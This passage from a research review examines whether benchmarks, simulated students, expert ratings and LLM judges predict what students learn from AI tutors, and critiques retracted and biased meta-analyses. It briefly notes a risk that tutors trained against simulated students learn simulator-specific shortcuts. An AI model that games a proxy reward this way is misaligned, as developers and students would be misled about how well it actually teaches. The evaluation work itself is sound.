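The simulated gain was also poor at separating good tutors from bad ones. Every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks. On one of these, MathTutorBench, their largest tutor roughly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared training methods using one model size and one training run per version, so the exact differences are uncertain.

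Training also changed how the tutor taught. It asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, which most teachers would welcome. But it stopped assigning independent work, because each conversation covered one problem and working alone would only help the student on later ones. The simulated student also can't remember anything between conversations. Its underlying model never changes, so any improvement disappears once the messages from the lesson are gone. This makes it impossible to test retention, a major goal of tutoring. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) lists shortcuts that work only on a particular simulator among the main risks of this kind of training.

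Yang and colleagues report the most encouraging result for training tutors with simulated students. Competitive chess players rated explanations from three tutors without knowing which was which. They judged explanations free of misleading errors 90.5% of the time for the tutor trained with StudentSim, 71.6% for the one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and 75.7% for the one that had no reinforcement learning. The StudentSim tutor also ranked first for quality of guidance and personalization.

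However, its reward included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a bonus for following the intended teaching style, and the GPT-5.4 version had neither. The penalty and bonus correspond closely to accuracy and personalization, where it had its largest leads. On guidance quality, it led GPT-5.4 by only 3.31 to 3.08 on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The raters were strong players judging explanations, so their ratings don't measure whether learners would improve at chess.

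### Real students who go their own way

Simulated students usually answer whatever the tutor asks, but real students often don't. In Tennessee, students wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Neagu and colleagues studied this difference in 9,490 chats from nine datasets. An LLM judge rated each turn on how much scaffolding the tutor gave, such as hints and guiding questions, and on the student's uptake. Average uptake ranges from −1, when the student ignores the tutor's guidance and sets the direction herself, to +1, when she follows it.

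| Type of chat | Datasets | Average uptake in each dataset | Correlation between scaffolding and uptake in each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dialogues in which a tutor leads | 4 | 0.59 to 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.25 |
| Real students using AI tutors designed to scaffold | 3 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Real students using chatbots not designed to scaffold | 2 | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.19 to 0.32 |

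Students in the benchmark dialogues nearly always went along with the tutor. When real students used AI tutors, uptake was around 0.3 in two of the three datasets. The third dataset, at 0.68, was a set of Khan Academy chats selected as examples of effective use, so it probably overstates how cooperative students usually are.

In the benchmark dialogues, the correlation between scaffolding and uptake across all four datasets is close to zero. Uptake there is so uniformly high that scaffolding has little variation to explain. In the two groups of real deployments, the correlations are 0.35 and 0.31. Neagu and colleagues call the correlations negligible, which fits the benchmark dialogues, but those in the real deployments are better described as weak. Even there, scaffolding would account for only about a tenth of the variation in uptake. Part of the correlation may also come from uptake affecting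 scaffolding, since a chatbot can only keep offering hints to a student who doesn't insist on the answer.

The uptake scores are less reliable than the scaffolding scores. Two human raters agreed with the judge's uptake scores about 79% of the time, and agreed only moderately with each other. This matters more for small differences between datasets than for the large gap between benchmark chats and real ones.

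Real students may also cooperate more with human tutors than with chatbots. One of the benchmark datasets contains the Eedi chats that Scarlatos and colleagues used, in which real students talked to human tutors, and its average uptake was 0.76. Neagu and colleagues argue that students can ignore a chatbot with little social consequence, because nobody is there to find them rude or slow. If they are right, a simulator that imitated the Eedi students perfectly would still be too cooperative for testing a chatbot that students use alone.

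Students bypass a tutor's guidance by rephrasing a request, changing the subject or demanding the answer. In one chat, a university study platform's chatbot tutor kept asking guiding questions until the student insisted on the answer, then gave it.

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing guidance is not always bad for learning. They distinguish asking for just enough help to continue from asking the tutor to do the task. A student who ignores a guiding question because she has noticed a different gap in her knowledge may be managing her own learning well. Someone who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer more than another hint. On this view, low uptake often means the tutor's plan doesn't fit the student's goal, and scoring only the tutor doesn't reveal the mismatch.

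The argument is plausible and fits the gains at Middlebury, where most students asked for explanations. But we can't tell from the nine datasets how often bypassing is harmless, because Neagu and colleagues did not compare uptake with later test scores. The Turkish experiment also suggests that students' own goals can work against learning.

A simulator that tested tutors under these conditions would have to give its simulated students a reason to study, a deadline and the ability to close the window. Its developers would also need records of what real students learned when they followed the tutor's guidance and when they refused it.

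## Whether benchmark scores and expert ratings predict learning

Rubric scores, expert approval and a simulated student's progress are stand-ins for what real students learn. Medical researchers also use stand-ins, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial that measures deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They have studied for decades when to trust these measures.

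### What a proxy has to do

Patients whose hearts produce many irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress those beats looked like a way to save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts how one such drug won approval on that basis. A trial called CAST then gave one of two such drugs to 755 heart attack patients and a placebo to 743. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers stopped the trial after patients had been in it for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with the placebo.

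The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were linked to a higher risk of death. But the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, and that harm outweighed any benefit. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what would rule it out. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, his key criterion was that the surrogate should capture all of the treatment's effect on the real outcome. For an AI tutor, three things would have to be true of a proxy such as a rubric score or a count of finished problems:

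- The tutor changes the proxy.
- The proxy changes learning.
- The tutor does not affect learning by any other route.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If it held for finished problems, two students who had finished the same number would be expected to learn the same amount, whichever tutor each had used. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard" for medicine. It is no easier to meet in education, because a tutor also affects how hard a student thinks about each problem.

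A developer who only wants to know which of two tutors is better needs less from a proxy. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, under which a gain on a surrogate, or proxy, guarantees a gain on the outcome. For tutors, the conditions are that (1) students with higher proxy scores learn more under either tutor, (2) the new tutor raises the proxy throughout the range of scores, and (3) among students with the same proxy score, those with the new tutor learn at least as much as those with the old one. These conditions allow the new tutor to affect learning in ways the proxy doesn't capture, as long as those effects aren't harmful.

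### More finished problems, less learning

In a hypothetical example, tutor A writes the first step of every problem, while tutor B has students find it themselves. Students finish more problems with tutor A, but they never practice deciding how to begin, which lowers their scores on an unaided test by 12 points.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained on the unaided test | 2 × problems finished − 12 | 2 × problems finished |
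| Average number of problems finished | 9 | 6 |
| Average gain | 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Gain of a student who finishes 8 problems | 4 | 16 |

Among students using the same tutor, each extra problem finished goes with two more points of learning, so the two are perfectly correlated. But students using tutor A finish 50% more problems than students using tutor B and learn half as much. Moving a class from tutor B to tutor A adds three problems per student, which raises learning by 6 points, but the switch also lowers learning by 12 points in other ways, so each student learns 6 points less overall.

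A company that has usage records and test scores only for tutor A would see the perfect correlation and reasonably conclude that finished problems measure learning. If it then compared the tutors by the number of problems finished, it would choose the wrong one. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the same point about medicine, that a measure can correlate strongly with the outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it.

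A proxy can also mislead when a tutor raises it for students who don't benefit and lowers it for students who do. Suppose half of a class is strong and learns nothing from extra problems, and the other half is weak and gains 2 points from each. If a tutor leads each strong student to do four more problems and each weak student to do two fewer, the average number of problems rises by one, but the average gain falls by 2 points.

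A proxy therefore needs to be tested across several tutors. Researchers would have to assign students to tutors at random, measure both the proxy and students' unaided scores, and check whether students learn more from the tutors that do better on the proxy. Each tutor supplies only one data point, however many students use it.

### StudentBench: 13 AI tutors and an unaided test

In a study published in September 2026, Northcutt and colleagues recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, and paid each $50 for a session. Participants took a 27-question practice GRE test in either mathematics (the Quantitative section) or reading and vocabulary (Verbal), and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help.

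Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, because old ones may have been in the language models' training data. Half of the participants took the tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty could not be mistaken for learning. The human tutors, nine for each section, had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years. They taught by video call, while the AI tutors used text chat.

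Each section had 13 AI tutors, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Each tutor received the same short instructions and the student's first test, then planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and held the conversation.

| Difference in learning gain, in percentage points | Quantitative | Verbal | Both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors minus videos (95% interval) | 6.86 (4.02 to 9.69) | 5.47 (2.46 to 8.47) | 6.15 (4.08 to 8.21) |
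| Human tutors minus videos (95% interval) | 6.27 (1.72 to 10.82) | 7.52 (3.17 to 11.87) | 7.04 (3.88 to 10.20) |
| AI tutors minus human tutors (90% interval) | 0.88 (−1.80 to 3.56) | −2.19 (−4.31 to −0.07) | −0.58 (−2.18 to 1.03) |

Scores on the first test had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the AI tutors' lead over the videos is roughly 0.3 SD, a good result for one hour. The participants who watched videos also improved, by 7.8 points, presumably from reviewing their mistakes and getting used to the test. A company that reported only its students' before-and-after gain would therefore have credited the tutors with more than twice their actual contribution.

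Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. Statistical equivalence is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a real one. To establish it, researchers choose a margin and show that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. Northcutt and colleagues set a margin of 4.09 points either way for both sections together, and the interval lies well inside it. But the margin is generous, since it is two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos. An AI tutor that fell 4 points short of the human tutors would have less than half their effect.

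Equivalence did not hold for Verbal. The interval extends beyond the margin and lies entirely below zero, so the human tutors were probably a little better. The Quantitative result depends on the analysis. In a simpler check that grouped students by their human tutor and did not adjust for starting scores, the researchers could not establish equivalence in either section. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and 102 of these were linked through shared tutors or students who took both sections, so they contain less information than 140 independent sessions would. When the researchers dropped the students who took both sections, the overall difference shrank to −0.05 points and equivalence held.

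The abstract also reports that the best AI tutor beat the human tutors in five of seven topic areas. This is less impressive than it sounds because the best was chosen from 13 AI tutors. If all the tutors, human and AI, had taught equally well, luck alone would have put some AI tutor ahead of the humans in about six of the seven areas.

The study also can't show whether the gains lasted, because the second test came right after the tutoring. No group spent the hour doing GRE problems alone, which was the comparison the Turkish AI tutor failed to beat. The AI group's results also leave out people who barely took part, although including them changes the gap with human tutors only from −0.58 to −0.43. Handshake AI ran and paid for the study, but it has released the data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

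### Expert rankings against learning gains

Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the AI tutors in three ways that did not involve test scores. For two of the rankings, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of AI lesson plans written for the same student, without knowing which models had produced them. In 2,028 comparisons, they judged both the planning and the practice problems. For the third, a program searched the tutoring transcripts for six patterns that education research has linked to good teaching, such as asking the student to explain her reasoning or inviting her to try a problem early.

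The tutors differed clearly in the rankings but much less in learning gains. On lesson plans and practice problems, most pairs of models had non-overlapping confidence intervals, and Anthropic's Claude models did well in all three rankings. The table lists seven of the twelve AI tutors that taught both sections.

| Tutor | Average share of the six patterns present in a session | Gain from first to second test, in points |
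|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Claude Opus 5 showed the most of these patterns but came tenth of the twelve AI tutors on learning. Human tutors showed the fewest and beat nine of the AI tutors on learning, though the comparison of patterns is unfair to them because the program was reading transcripts of speech. Northcutt and colleagues do not report how any of the three rankings correlates with learning. Their published figures give a rank correlation of −0.01 between the conversation score and the learning gain across the twelve AI tutors.

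The study can't show that good teaching behavior doesn't matter. Each tutor's average gain comes from about 160 sessions and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all twelve tutors taught equally well, their averages would still have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the actual figure is 1.3. Northcutt and colleagues' own test found no detectable difference among the twelve. The order of the tutors by learning gain is therefore mostly luck, and even a perfect ranking of how well they really teach might correlate with these gains at only about 0.4. With twelve tutors, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be distinguishable from chance.

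The same caution applies to the correlations the paper does report across the twelve tutors, none of which is distinguishable from zero. Learning gains correlate at 0.38 with the cost of running the model, 0.20 with the number of messages students sent, and −0.01 with the model's response time.

The study shows that the differences experts see between tutors are much larger than the differences in what students learned in an hour. Any real difference in teaching between these models is probably no more than a few points on the test. A study would need about 900 students per model to reliably detect a 2-point difference between two of them. A developer who switches to a model with much better lesson plans should expect at most a small change in learning.

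The expert ratings predicted students' complaints about practice problems, which are closer to what the experts had judged, better than they predicted learning. Students could press a button to say they disagreed with the marked answer to a problem. Tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred got fewer of these complaints, with a rank correlation of 0.77. GPT-5.4 mini got the most, on about 11% of the mathematics problems students answered, but its students still gained 13.0 points, close to the average of 13.8 for the twelve tutors.

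### Telling a tutor how to teach

Another way to test a proxy is to change it deliberately and measure whether students learn more. Developers can raise a tutor's rubric score by describing good teaching in its instructions, as GPT-4o's results on MathTutorBench showed.

Before the main study, Northcutt and colleagues compared short and detailed instructions for three models tutoring Quantitative students. The short instructions left most of the teaching decisions to the model. The detailed ones told it to let students attempt problems before giving hints, to help them find their own mistakes and to ask for explanations, all of which rubrics tend to reward. Students gained an average of 14.3 points with the short instructions and 8.9 with the detailed ones, and they gained more with the short instructions for each model.

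Later groups of students, who used two other models, showed the opposite. Students who used Claude Opus 5 gained 18.8 points with detailed instructions and 15.3 with short ones, and those who used Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 19.2 and 14.7. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment for starting scores. The first comparison included only 81 and 54 sessions, and the later ones compared students from different periods. These results don't establish whether better teaching instructions help at all, and they give no reason to assume that a higher rubric score will lead to higher test scores.

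### From faster replies to larger gains

Some tutors that ranked poorly with experts still taught well, and Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps to explain this. In 1,137 Quantitative sessions, they found three linked associations, after adjusting for the student's first score, the AI tutor and the order of the tests:

- Each 10 seconds of extra waiting for a reply went with 5.2 fewer messages from the student.
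- Each 10 extra messages went with 0.52 more practice problems solved on the first attempt.
- Each 10 extra problems solved this way went with 5.6 more points of learning gain.

Reply speed appears to affect learning through the student's activity, as a good proxy should, but multiplying the links together gives a very small effect. Replies that come 10 seconds sooner would lead to 5.2 more messages, which would lead to 0.27 more solved problems, which would add 0.15 points. The typical reply took 1.9 seconds from the fastest tutor and 31 seconds from the slowest, a difference that amounts to less than half a point by this calculation. The AI tutors beat the videos by almost 7 points in the same section. GPT-5.5 Pro, the slowest tutor, also had the second-highest gain.

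The links may not be causal, since quick learners would probably solve more practice problems and gain more with any tutor. The researchers also tried several definitions of speed, engagement and practice, and chose which to present after seeing the results. After they corrected for running 276 tests, the Quantitative associations remained significant, but the Verbal ones did not. When they checked whether students who wrote more in the first half hour solved more problems in the second half hour, the Quantitative result was no longer significant.

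As a sign of how much a tutor teaches, response time has almost nothing to offer in these data.

### Rating lessons and measuring what students gained

Most benchmarks that use a language model as a judge justify it by showing that it agrees with experts. To test whether this agreement is enough, Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. They compared the ratings with those of trained human observers and with how much the teachers' students learned.

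The transcripts come from a three-year study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four school districts. Certified observers had scored videos of the lessons on two established instruments, one for mathematics teaching and one for classrooms in general. Each model read part of a transcript and scored it on the same scales. The main analysis used four of these scales: managing behavior, classroom discussion, precise mathematical language, and dealing with students' errors.

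Hardy and Kim assessed learning using value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' test scores. A statistical model predicts each class's average score from its previous scores, its students' backgrounds and similar information. If the model predicts an average of 60 points and the class averages 64, the teacher's value added is +4. Researchers widely regard these measures as the best available estimate of a teacher's effect when students aren't randomly assigned to teachers.

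Value-added scores are also noisy. A class has only a couple of dozen students, so a few of them having a bad day or a difficult year can change its average. Hardy and Kim compare predicting a teacher's value added to predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one season to the next. Their task was harder, because each rating covers a few minutes of one lesson, while the value-added score covers a whole year.

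Kendall's tau measures how well a model's ratings of lessons agree with student gains by comparing lessons in pairs. A pair agrees if the teacher of the higher-rated lesson also had students who gained more. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a tau of 0.10 means that about 55% of pairs agree and 45% disagree.

Even the trained observers' ratings predicted value added little better than chance, with a tau between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four scales. Earlier studies that averaged many ratings found ordinary correlations of about 0.09 for the mathematics instrument and 0.18 for the general one, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in value added. A benchmark judge that matched the experts perfectly would predict learning just as weakly.

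The models did worse. In many cases, they gave higher ratings to lessons from teachers whose students gained less. Their ratings resembled one another's more than the observers', and models that agreed more with the observers did not predict student gains any better. A few smaller or older models predicted gains slightly better but matched the observers less well. Hardy and Kim think these models were often not following the rating scale and had picked up on superficial features of the transcripts that happened to correlate with higher gains.

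Combining models often made their scores match student gains less closely. When Hardy and Kim gave more weight to models that scored well on a test of teaching knowledge, the typical tau for dealing with students' errors fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. Counting only the lessons on which all the models in a group agreed also lowered the scores for behavior management. Averaging removes errors that differ between models, but these models made the same errors. Changing the model or prompt did not reliably help, nor did using versions that reason at length before answering.

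### Could noise explain it?

Hardy and Kim tested whether value-added scores are too unreliable to show a link with ratings. Before the main analysis, they ran seven checks on whether the human observers' ratings were positively linked to value added. Three of the four scales passed all seven, and the scale for dealing with errors passed five. The link was weak but real, so the data could have shown a positive link for the models if there was one. They also repeated the analysis after adjusting for class size, students' backgrounds, the school, the district and other factors. The models' average tau was still −0.16 (range −0.21 to −0.11), and it was negative on every scale.

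The negative sign of the correlation is their best argument. Random noise in the value-added scores could explain a weak correlation, because it pulls correlations towards zero, but it would not normally make a positive relationship look consistently negative.

The negative result is still open to doubt. All 16 models rated the same lessons and gave very similar ratings, so their agreement is closer to one test than to 16. If the teachers with high value added in this sample happened to sound less polished, every model would show the same pattern. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that how earlier researchers chose the lessons may have introduced hidden influences. The lessons also come from a few grades in one subject. A second set of transcripts with value-added scores would resolve much of this doubt, but the only other one Hardy and Kim know of is not public.

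The safest conclusion is that models whose ratings agreed more with experts' ratings did not predict what students learned any better. It is much less certain that the models rate worse teaching higher.

### Judging lessons and tutoring students

Neither study supports using a rubric score or an expert rating to estimate how much students will learn. In StudentBench, expert ratings clearly separated the AI tutors, but the tutors' students had gains too similar to tell which tutor taught best. In the classroom study, students' gains differed between teachers, but the models' ratings of the lessons did not predict those gains.

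Hardy and Kim asked models to judge teaching, while the StudentBench models did the teaching themselves, so their results together don't prove that benchmarks are useless. A model may explain geometry well to one student and still be poor at recognizing which of two fourth-grade lessons is better. The negative results for lesson ratings are therefore not evidence that AI tutors teach badly, nor do the GRE gains show that a model can judge teaching.

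Classroom transcripts are also harder to judge than tutoring chats. A transcript of a lesson leaves out the board, the worksheets and most of what the quiet students were doing, whereas the judge of a tutoring chat can read everything the tutor and student said. Benchmarks such as TutorBench also use narrower criteria, such as whether a reply gave away the answer, which a model can judge more reliably than it can rate the quality of a discussion from 1 to 7. So an LLM judge could plausibly do better on tutoring than the 16 models did on lessons.

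The outcomes also differ. A teacher's value added reflects a year of instruction, and one short extract is weak evidence about a whole year. With a GRE tutor, the whole treatment is one hour and the test follows immediately, so a link between the quality of the conversation and the gain is easier to find.

Researchers could look for such a link inexpensively by having an LLM judge apply an existing rubric to all 2,139 AI tutoring sessions in StudentBench's released data, then comparing the scores with each student's gain. With that many sessions, they could detect a correlation as low as about 0.06. But a positive result would have the same weakness as the perfect correlation under tutor A, because students who learn quickly probably also bring out better conversations. To find out whether raising the rubric score raises learning, researchers would have to randomly assign students to two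 versions of one tutor, one of which scores much higher on the rubric, and give everyone an unaided test.

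## Reviews and pooled estimates

Most experiments on AI tutors are too small to give a precise answer on their own. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate that should be more precise. In 2025, two meta-analyses of ChatGPT reported very large gains, but other researchers have since found serious faults in the averages and the underlying studies.

### How a meta-analysis averages

A reviewer first converts each study's result to an effect size, usually Hedges' g, which is the difference between group means, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. She then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise studies. The weights depend on whether she assumes that every study measured the same true effect, as these three invented studies show.

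| Invented study | Students | What it compared | Effect | Weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Weight if true effects differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | ChatGPT in both lesson and test, against neither | 0.90 SD | 3% | 21% |
| B | 200 | ChatGPT's comments on essays, against no comments | 0.40 SD | 16% | 36% |
| C | 1,000 | AI tutor against a textbook, with an unaided test | 0.05 SD | 81% | 42% |
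| Average | | | | 0.13 SD | 0.36 SD |

Education reviewers usually make the second assumption, called a random-effects model. It is more realistic, because even a large study describes only one setting. But it gives small studies much more influence, and here it nearly triples the average.

Neither average is the answer to a question that a school might ask. Study A measured performance with help, study B measured the value of getting any comments at all, and study C measured learning. Real experiments on AI differ in similar ways. Contractor and Reyes point out that many test a customized system instead of an ordinary chatbot, some compare AI with a strong alternative, and many let students decide how long to study.

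### Two large averages from 2025

Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies in a paper published in May 2025 and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD. If that were right, ChatGPT would have roughly twice the average effect of human tutoring and would move the average student to about the 81st percentile. They also reported gains of about 0.46 SD in students' perceptions of learning and in higher-order thinking, and recommended broad use of ChatGPT across grade levels. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times.

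In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic reported numerous mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the studies, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026. According to the *Retraction Note* (2026), the editor no longer had confidence in the analysis or its conclusions, and Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction.

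The other widely cited review, by Deng and colleagues, pooled 62 studies and found an effect of 0.70 SD. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, note the retraction of Wang and Fan's paper but mention no correction or retraction of Deng and colleagues' review. The two reviews are not fully independent, because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 studies were also in Deng and colleagues' set.

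### What the pooled studies compared

Lawson and colleagues went back to the original studies in both reviews to check whether the ChatGPT group and the comparison group had similar teaching methods, similar practice for the test and the same amount of time.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Comparison group's teaching not described | 20 | 14 |
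| Teaching methods clearly matched | 11 | 4 |
| Methods, practice and time all clearly matched | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the test | 7 | 8 |
| Direct measure of learning, without ChatGPT in the test | 41 | 28 |

In one of the studies, students used ChatGPT to translate a text during the test while the comparison group translated it by hand, so the result measures performance with a tool. Most of the other comparisons that did not measure learning directly used outcomes such as motivation or students' own reports. Wang and Fan's set also included a duplicate, a study without a comparison group and another meta-analysis.

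Where teaching methods clearly differed between groups, the difference nearly always favored the ChatGPT group. For example, students using ChatGPT might get feedback on their work while the others got none. A gain could then come from having any feedback at all, and a worksheet with solutions might have produced the same gain.

Much of the problem is missing information. When Lawson and colleagues gave unclear studies the benefit of the doubt, 43 of the 63 comparisons in the first review and 29 of the 46 in the second passed all three checks. Many of the experiments may have been fair, but the papers did not describe them well enough to tell.

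Students' use of ChatGPT during tests can't explain all the gains. Among the 41 direct measures of learning in Deng and colleagues' review, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in two. But only one of those 27 comparisons had clearly matched groups.

Lawson and colleagues did not calculate a new average, but *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) calculated one for programming, pooling ten studies that compared learning with and without generative AI. The average effect was 0.14 SD, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.47. Results varied widely across the studies, and an important reason was whether students still had AI during the test.

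### Studies that nobody published

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Suppose many teams each use 40 students to test a chatbot that has no effect on learning. By chance, a few teams will find a statistically significant gain, which in a study of that size has to be at least about 0.62 SD. If journals published only those studies, the average gain in a meta-analysis would be about 0.74 SD. This is an extreme case, because journals do publish null results on ChatGPT, but it shows that selective publication of small studies can produce figures like those in the 2025 reviews even when students learn nothing from the chatbot.

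Statisticians try to correct for publication bias by estimating which results are missing, for instance from how much larger effects are in small studies than in large ones. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors corrected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI and language models. The average fell by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323.

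Their prediction interval, the range where a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −1.52 to 1.91 SD. If effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower scores in about two out of five new settings. The researchers found no subgroup of studies with consistent benefits and no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023. A school therefore learns almost nothing about a particular tutor from the average.

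*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* applies the same kind of correction to Wang and Fan's review and finds no evidence of a benefit for any of the three outcomes. This does not show that ChatGPT has no effect. The corrections are also uncertain, because small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision of students.

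Other audits are just as critical. In a post that the National Education Policy Center republished as *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson quotes Patrick O'Neill's finding that none of the meta-analyses he examined provided a valid basis for its claims. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a new review that found favorable meta-analyses fatally flawed.

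Williamson worries that technology companies will become the main trusted source of evidence, since academic research has lost credibility and companies can pay for trials. This concern is reasonable because many of the best trials involve Google, Eedi or Khan Academy. But registering outcomes in advance limits what a company can hide, and the flat Star Maths result from Eedi and Google DeepMind's trial is public.

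Pooled estimates also go out of date quickly. Deng and colleagues included studies up to August 2024 and Wang and Fan up to February 2025, before the release of any current model. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, which researchers update as new studies appear. It cites a review of science and technology subjects that had found only four mathematics studies by May 7, 2026. Frequent updates solve the problem of outdated models, but they don't help if the new studies have the same faults as the old ones.

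### How large effects usually are

Kraft proposed calling effects on standardized achievement tests in randomized trials small if they are below 0.05 SD, medium from 0.05 to below 0.20, and large at 0.20 or more. An effect of 0.87 SD would be more than four times the threshold for a large one, which should make readers suspicious of how researchers measured it.

Effects are usually smaller in larger trials. In the trials Kraft collected, the average effect was about 0.30 SD with 100 or fewer students and 0.05 SD with more than 2,000. Human tutoring programs show the same pattern. Publication bias and the difficulty of running a program well in many schools at once probably each explain part of it.

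The size of the measured gain also depends on the test. Based on Kraft's comparison of narrow and broad tests, a gain of 0.40 SD on a quiz about last week's lesson might be only 0.10 to 0.20 SD on a standardized test.

A longer trial can produce a larger or smaller effect. Students get more help in a longer trial, and the effect of Eedi's ordinary platform grew in its second year. But students also have more time to forget, as those at Middlebury did within a week. Among AI tutors, an hour of GRE tutoring produced about 0.3 SD on an immediate test, and a school year with Khanmigo and Khan Academy produced 0.06 SD. These studies differ in their students, tests and comparison groups, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone, but the one-hour result would clearly have been a poor predictor of the year-long one.

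### Stanford's two reviews

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, leaves out weak studies and describes the rest without averaging their results. It started with more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured the effect of AI on students in US schools, and many were very short, sometimes a single 20-minute session. AI usually improved students' work while they had it, but its effects on later tests without AI were mixed.

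Stanford SCALE published an update on November 10, 2026. Walker, Fesler and colleagues considered 868 new papers, 201 of them experiments or quasi-experiments. A language model helped screen the papers, and researchers read 97 and accepted 32, bringing the total to 52. Forty-two of the 52 concern AI tools for students, and five of the new studies took place in US schools.

The update supports earlier findings that students who hand their work to AI can end up knowing less, and that students often like AI tools that do not help them learn. In a Brazilian experiment, undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test. In studies of data analysis, conversational study and programming, AI improved undergraduates' experience or reduced their workload without improving their learning.

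The update expresses less confidence that specialized tutors are better than ordinary chatbots. The March review had concluded that tools with guardrails showed more promise, partly because of the Turkish experiment. Since then, Cao and colleagues have compared two kinds of AI feedback with 199 US college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. The results may differ from those in Turkey because the US students got answers as feedback on practice tasks, while the Turkish students could ask for an answer before trying.

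In a German study of 241 students in grades 7 to 9, prompts that encouraged better study strategies did not improve on standard ChatGPT. Anand and Idan found that US engineering undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT for three days knew more than those who used other resources, consistent with the Middlebury result. In a Spanish experiment, an adaptive system restricted some students' access to AI. These students scored higher than those with unlimited access but no higher than those without AI, a result closer to that of the Turkish experiment.

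Walker and colleagues conclude that what a tool provides matters more than whether it is an educational product. That fits these studies, but some of the disagreement between them may be due to chance. Suppose an AI tutor always raises scores by 0.20 SD and many teams test it, each with 100 students per group. Only about 29% of the teams would find a statistically significant gain, so a reviewer who counted positive and null results would call the evidence mixed.

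SCALE's standard for strong evidence is about whether the comparison is fair, not sample size. At least six of the 28 new student studies had fewer than 60 participants. One of them gave half of its 58 high school students an AI version of a textbook and found gains that lasted several days. A study with 29 students in each group would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.75 SD or more, unless it adjusted for earlier scores. Any significant gain in such a study is probably an overestimate.

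Most of the new studies took place in universities. They found gains up to a week after the lesson but no later, so the update provides no evidence of long-term gains.

*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reviews more than 75 studies, most of them randomized, and finds "some cause for optimism". In January, Deming had found only a few good studies, which showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. His new review and SCALE's update both give more reason for hope because they now include well-designed experiments in which ordinary chatbots helped students learn.

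### What studies of AI tutors measure

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, by Sayantan Adak and colleagues, reviews 88 studies of conversational AI tutors published mainly between 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 77 (87.5%) judged the quality of the teaching, and 34 (38.6%) measured learner or task outcomes afterwards.

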